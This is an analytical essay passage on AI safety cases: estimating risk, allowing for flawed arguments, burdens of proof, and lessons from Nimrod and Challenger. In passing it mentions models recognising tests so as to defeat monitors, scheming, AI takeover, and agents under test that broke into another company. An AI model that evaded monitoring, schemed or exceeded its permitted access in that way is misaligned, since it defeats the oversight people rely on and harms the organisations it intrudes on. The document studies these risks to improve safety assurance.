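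### Ranking options with a rough model

Touzet and colleagues list validated mappings from laboratory tests to real-world risk as work researchers still have to do. Until those mappings exist, an untested model may at least rank options correctly. Suppose a rough model predicts $10 million of damage a year if a developer vets its users and $30 million if it doesn't. If the model underestimates the number of attackers by a factor of ten, both figures are far too low, but vetting is still the safer choice.

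The ranking is more reliable when the two estimates share their errors. If each estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the truth, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of ranking the options correctly is about 71%. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.9, the chance is 96%. Two ways of releasing the same model share most of their inputs, so their errors should be highly correlated. Estimates for cyberattacks and biological weapons have much less in common, so their ranking deserves less trust.

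Rankings are less useful for deciding whether to release a model at all, because not releasing it will usually rank as the least risky option. To justify release, the developer has to weigh the risk against the benefits, which requires an absolute estimate of the risk.

The estimate need not be precise if it is far below the limit. A model that could be wrong by a factor of 100 can still support a claim that damage will stay below $1 billion a year if its estimate is $1 million. The nine cyber models described earlier do not have that margin, since the range for one kind of ransomware attack already extends past $1 billion. For catastrophes without precedent, nobody knows how wrong a model could be, so a developer cannot tell how large a margin it needs.

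### When the argument itself is wrong

A safety case with good evidence for every premise may still contain a mistake that its writers and reviewers missed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters when the claimed risk is very small. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*)P(not *A*).

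The figure in a safety case is P(*X*|*A*), the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a million. If the argument has a 1% chance of being unsound, and the risk is then one in a thousand, the total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 11 in a million.

About ten of the eleven come from the possibility of a mistake. Changing one input at a time shows where extra work would help:

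| Change | Total risk, per million |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| The safety case's own figure falls to one in a billion | 10 |
| The chance of an unsound argument falls to 0.1% | 2 |
| The chance of an unsound argument rises to 10% | 101 |
| The risk given an unsound argument rises to one in a hundred | 101 |

Better test results would hardly change the total, even if they made the safety case's own figure a thousand times smaller. Checking the argument carefully could reduce the total by more than four-fifths.

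When a safety case puts the risk at one in a million, the uncertainty could mean that the true risk is lower, but almost all other plausible figures are higher. Ord and colleagues point out that the reverse holds when an argument claims that a disaster is nearly certain, because the possibility of error then makes the disaster less likely.

### Where the numbers could come from

Error rates in other fields give a rough idea of how often serious arguments fail. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The retraction rate is a lower bound on the rate of flawed papers, because many are never retracted. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1–2% of cases, even though the calculations are simple and lives depend on them.

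Longer arguments offer more opportunities for error. Ord and colleagues discuss a paper on whether a particle collider in New York State, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, could turn the Earth into "strange matter". The paper argued in about 30 steps that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being unsound.

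The collider ran for five years before other researchers noticed a real flaw in the argument. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, without accounting for the absence of observers if the planet had been destroyed. The corrected analysis put the risk from colliders even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. An unsound argument can therefore have a true conclusion, so the formula needs the chance of catastrophe given a mistake as well as the chance of the mistake.

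Some scientists have claimed much smaller probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist speaking at Oxford mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a number is of little use to a court if the chance of a mistake in the argument is dozens of orders of magnitude greater.

The best evidence of how often AI safety arguments are unsound would be a record of how often reviewers found serious flaws in published safety cases, or how often later events contradicted them. Very little of this evidence exists. The review of DeepMind's safety case found important gaps. One case is too few to estimate an error rate, but the result makes a 1% chance of error look optimistic. Two of the reviewers tried to weigh the evidence formally by asking whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They did not publish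 numbers because the inputs were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

The chance of catastrophe given an unsound argument is even harder to estimate. A developer could start from how likely people would think catastrophe was without the safety case. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. These forecasts cover all AI systems, so they are probably too high for any one model, and nobody can yet check them.

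The project also forecasts smaller disasters, starting at a loss of £1 billion or 1,000 lives. Harford thinks these may tell us something about larger risks, because people can observe whether they happen. Ord and colleagues recommend the same kind of check. The check would be most informative for catastrophes that are larger versions of ordinary cybercrime or accidents, and much less informative for an AI takeover, which might have no small versions.

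### Adding a second argument

A second, independent argument for the same conclusion can reduce the effect of a mistake in the first. Suppose a developer has two independent arguments, each with a 1% chance of being unsound, and either is enough to show that the risk is one in a million. Suppose also that the risk is one in a thousand if neither argument is sound. With one argument, the total risk is about 11 in a million. With two, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both are unsound, and the total risk falls to about 1.1 in a million.

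Physicists used this approach for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes it produced would quickly evaporate, that any that didn't would probably keep their electric charge, and that if both of these claims were wrong, dense stars would already show the effects of dangerous black holes. Each argument after the first covered some of the ways the earlier ones might fail. Ord and colleagues still thought the safety report should not be the final word, because so many lives were at stake.

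An AI developer could combine an argument that the model is incapable of harm with an argument that monitors would catch any harmful behaviour. But both might rely on tests that the model can recognise. If there is a 0.5% chance that this shared weakness defeats both arguments, the total risk returns to about 6 in a million. Evidence from outside the model, such as a hospital's ability to work without its computer network, would be more independent.

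How much this matters depends on how low a risk the developer claims. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues claimed that the risk of an event with 1,000 or more deaths was less than 1 in 10 million per year. If an unsound argument would leave a risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance that the argument is unsound would have to be below 1 in 10,000 to support that claim. A developer who claimed only that the risk was below 1 in 1,000 would need far less confidence in the argument, but the public might not accept that risk.

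### MIRI and the Breakthrough Journal

People have drawn opposite conclusions about AI from the absence of a tested model. In an essay published through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Collman, Rogero and Brewer, who do not speak for all of MIRI, argue that developers have not earned the confidence to proceed. They reviewed safety frameworks that five companies published between 2023 and early 2025, though several of those frameworks have since been replaced.

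Collman and colleagues compare AI development to walking into a minefield, where people need to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid the ones they still can't detect. The frameworks mostly dealt with known dangers. Anthropic, for instance, wrote in 2025 that it did not understand AI persuasion well enough to include it in its commitments. Collman and colleagues reply that an estimate showing that the risk is small would justify leaving it out, but a lack of understanding does not.

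They want every developer to publish its estimate of the total risk, including risk from pathways nobody has identified, along with the reliability of its safeguards and the remaining risk it accepts. If the risk is too high, the developer should stop or explain publicly why continuing is worthwhile. They expect disaster if anyone builds superintelligence at the present level of understanding, but their criticism of the frameworks does not depend on this.

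An essay in the Breakthrough Journal in November 2026 calls for more evidence from people who warn of catastrophe. Its two writers claim no special expertise in AI, but have spent much of their careers separating what they see as environmental alarmism from real environmental risks. They want people to examine the pathways, assumptions and mathematics behind claims of catastrophe. They expect that most new risks will turn out to resemble old ones and need less sweeping remedies than either side supposes.

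One of their examples is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They say RAND ruled out human extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, but found it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly producing powerful greenhouse gases. They ask why an AI system that could take over enough industry to produce those gases could not also make more warheads. This is a good objection to the comparison between the two, though it could equally mean that RAND dismissed the nuclear scenario too quickly.

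They also observe that the models in high-profile incidents were being trained or tested, and that OpenAI had deliberately disabled its standard safeguards before the Hugging Face break-in. This is a reason not to assume that released products will behave the same way, but it is less reassuring about the risks of training and testing, since the agents still broke into another company. The essay accepts that AI brings real risks of catastrophe, especially from people who misuse it.

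### Who bears the burden of proof

A burden of proof determines who loses the argument when the evidence is inconclusive. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the burden should depend on how much harm each kind of error would do. Emergency departments accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Because wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction would be so harmful, Price thinks the burden falls on those who want to set it aside. As a crude upper limit on acceptable risk, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights. The 11 in a million from the earlier example would be 110 times this limit.

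Price's example of a misplaced burden is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before the launch, engineers argued for hours that the cold made launching too dangerous, but managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Two of the 135 shuttle missions ended in disaster, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

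Others worry about letting large stakes alone shift the burden. An opinion piece from Homeland Security Newswire warns that once a calculation includes human extinction, almost any sacrifice to prevent it seems tolerable. With eight billion lives at stake, even a one-in-a-million risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* raises the issue of legitimacy, arguing that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom and that a probability without a validated model behind it is a poor explanation.

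Price responds to the worry about tiny probabilities by saying that many experts do not think the risk from AI is tiny. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable", but Harford notes that Hinton also said nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether expert judgement counts as evidence when no model supports it. Price thinks it has to count, because people often must choose before anything better is available.

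Rejecting expert judgement would weaken safety cases too, because a developer's estimate of one in a million is no more backed by a validated model than Hinton's 10%. The total risk estimate that Collman and colleagues ask for would also include a guess about unknown pathways. They accept this and argue that a published guess is easier to criticise and update than an assumption that the risk is negligible.

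The formula for error applies to alarming arguments as well as reassuring ones. Suppose an argument puts the chance of disaster at 95%, but has a 30% chance of being unsound, in which case the risk is 10%. The total risk is then about 70%. Allowing for error reduces this alarming estimate by about a quarter, whereas it multiplied the reassuring one by 11. But the formula doesn't determine how likely each argument is to be sound. Someone who thinks the alarming argument is 99% likely to be unsound, and sees almost no risk without it, would arrive at about 1%.

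The two sides are also partly talking about different decisions. It is reasonable to ask a company that exposes others to a risk to show that the risk is acceptable, and to ask a government that wants to ban something to show that it is dangerous. Both principles work until the company cannot show safety and the government cannot show danger, which is roughly the current situation with frontier AI.

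In that position, it makes sense to demand less proof for measures that impose little burden and can be reversed. Requiring a company to give outside reviewers access, or to delay a release by a few weeks, needs less justification than a permanent ban. Likewise, a developer should have to show more before publishing a model for anyone to download, because it cannot take the model back. If Collman and colleagues are right about superintelligence, the less burdensome measures would be far too weak to satisfy them. The Breakthrough writers would also get less than they ask for, because some precautions would go ahead without a complete account of how the harm would come about.

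### What a safety case is good for

A safety case that fails to prove its claim can still be useful because it reveals the assumptions behind the claim. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts that Lord Cullen, who led a public inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, described safety cases as an aid to thinking about risk and "not an end in themselves". For example, the reviewers could offer the CrowdStrike failure as a counterexample only because DeepMind's safety case stated openly that severe harm requires exceptional stealth.

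Joshua Clymer, who led the 2024 paper that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, expects safety cases to be valuable mostly because they help researchers think more clearly. Working on them made him consider misbehaviour that is too rare to appear in tests but could spread from one copy of a model to the others in use. He concluded that developers may need a variety of models that do not share weaknesses.

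The main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists it among the problems with safety cases that Leveson (2011) identified in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

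A safety case is weaker evidence when a biased process produces it. Suppose 90% of the systems that companies want to release are safe, and a company can write a persuasive safety case for 95% of the safe ones and 80% of the unsafe ones. A persuasive safety case then raises an outsider's confidence that a system is safe from 90% to only 91%. If the company could write one for just 10% of the unsafe systems, confidence would rise to 99%. The value of a safety case therefore depends heavily on how often companies fail to write a persuasive one for an unsafe system.

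### What happened to the Nimrod

The best-known example of this failure is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had prepared it with a Ministry of Defence team, and another company, QinetiQ, had acted as independent adviser.

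The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Many people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. *DesCert* (2022) argues that the safety case distracted from the simple requirement to keep fuel away from ignition sources outside the engines.

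Engineers in this case had a harm model, since they knew how leaking fuel and a hot surface could destroy an aircraft. The safety case failed because people did not look hard enough for places where fuel could reach a hot surface. A tested model of AI catastrophes would therefore not guarantee good safety cases, especially if developers took months of use without a disaster as proof that their AI systems were safe.

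However, the official review concluded that a properly conducted safety case would have prevented the loss of the Nimrod. In a 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave said his review had recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" so that people would concentrate on finding danger instead of assuming safety.

Evidence from whole industries is weaker. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* called this a bold statement. Offshore oil is dangerous work with or without safety cases, and industries often adopt them after disasters, so a high accident rate does not show that safety cases caused it. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) says the evidence is also inconclusive because industries write safety cases so differently that researchers cannot easily tell which features help. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider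 confirmation bias a credible objection, but observe that people could raise the same objection to other safety activities.

### Building doubt into the process

External reviewers often see a safety case only near the end, when the developer has most to lose from changing it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes that the people writing a safety case search from the beginning for "defeaters", or reasons the argument might be wrong. They would record each defeater and their answer to it, and would also consider a "countercase" for the opposite conclusion.

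The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case used this method, which Leveson herself had suggested, and set out to show that the model was unsafe to deploy. In one countercase, they argued that tests of a finished product cannot justify deployment without evidence about the organisation and its working methods. Ord and colleagues similarly recommend dividing experts into a blue team that tries to assess the risk objectively and a red team that tries to demonstrate it, with repeated rounds of criticism.

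Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks writing a safety case is likely to distort researchers' judgement because they have to argue that a model is safe. He would prefer them to collect evidence about its risks. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case involves collecting such evidence throughout development, so the criticism applies to a poor version of the method. This only partly answers him, since the Nimrod's flawed safety case came from an industry with long experience of the method. A company could reduce the problem by rewarding staff who find defeaters and by giving someone outside the project the power to reject the argument.

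### When comprehensive safety cases might be possible

Experts disagree about the prospects for safety cases partly because they have different catastrophes in mind. Buhl and colleagues think developers can already write rudimentary safety cases, but that future systems will probably require research breakthroughs. Clymer is more optimistic about misuse. He thinks companies could already provide high assurance against people using their models to make biological weapons, because some safeguards have withstood thousands of hours of attack by skilled testers and companies can watch the black market for ways to bypass them. But Collman and colleagues wrote that such protections tend to fail within days or minutes of a model's release.

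For AI far beyond human ability that might threaten extinction, Clymer does not expect companies to provide high assurance for at least five years. Researchers disagree on how to justify the safety of such a system, and they cannot learn by trial and error with dangerous ones. He thinks developers could still become more than 90% confident in its safety, and perhaps more than 95% with a couple of years of careful research. They would start with an AI system they had good reason to trust and have it help develop and check a more capable one, which would do the same for the next.

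Mistakes could accumulate along this chain. If each of ten handovers had a 99% chance of preserving safety, and failures were independent, all ten would succeed about 90% of the time. That may be a great achievement for such a difficult problem, but the remaining risk of about 10% is roughly 100,000 times the one-in-a-million risk in the earlier example.

Greenblatt argued in early 2025 that companies were unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases within about four years. They would need security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing their models, and much better protection against scheming. He also doubted that a company would slow down by itself if it could not make such a case. He and Clymer therefore favour risk reports in the near term, in which companies describe the dangers they have found without having to argue that a model is safe. A company can write an honest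 risk report without knowing how large the risk is, but regulators would still have to decide how to respond to a report that leaves this unknown.
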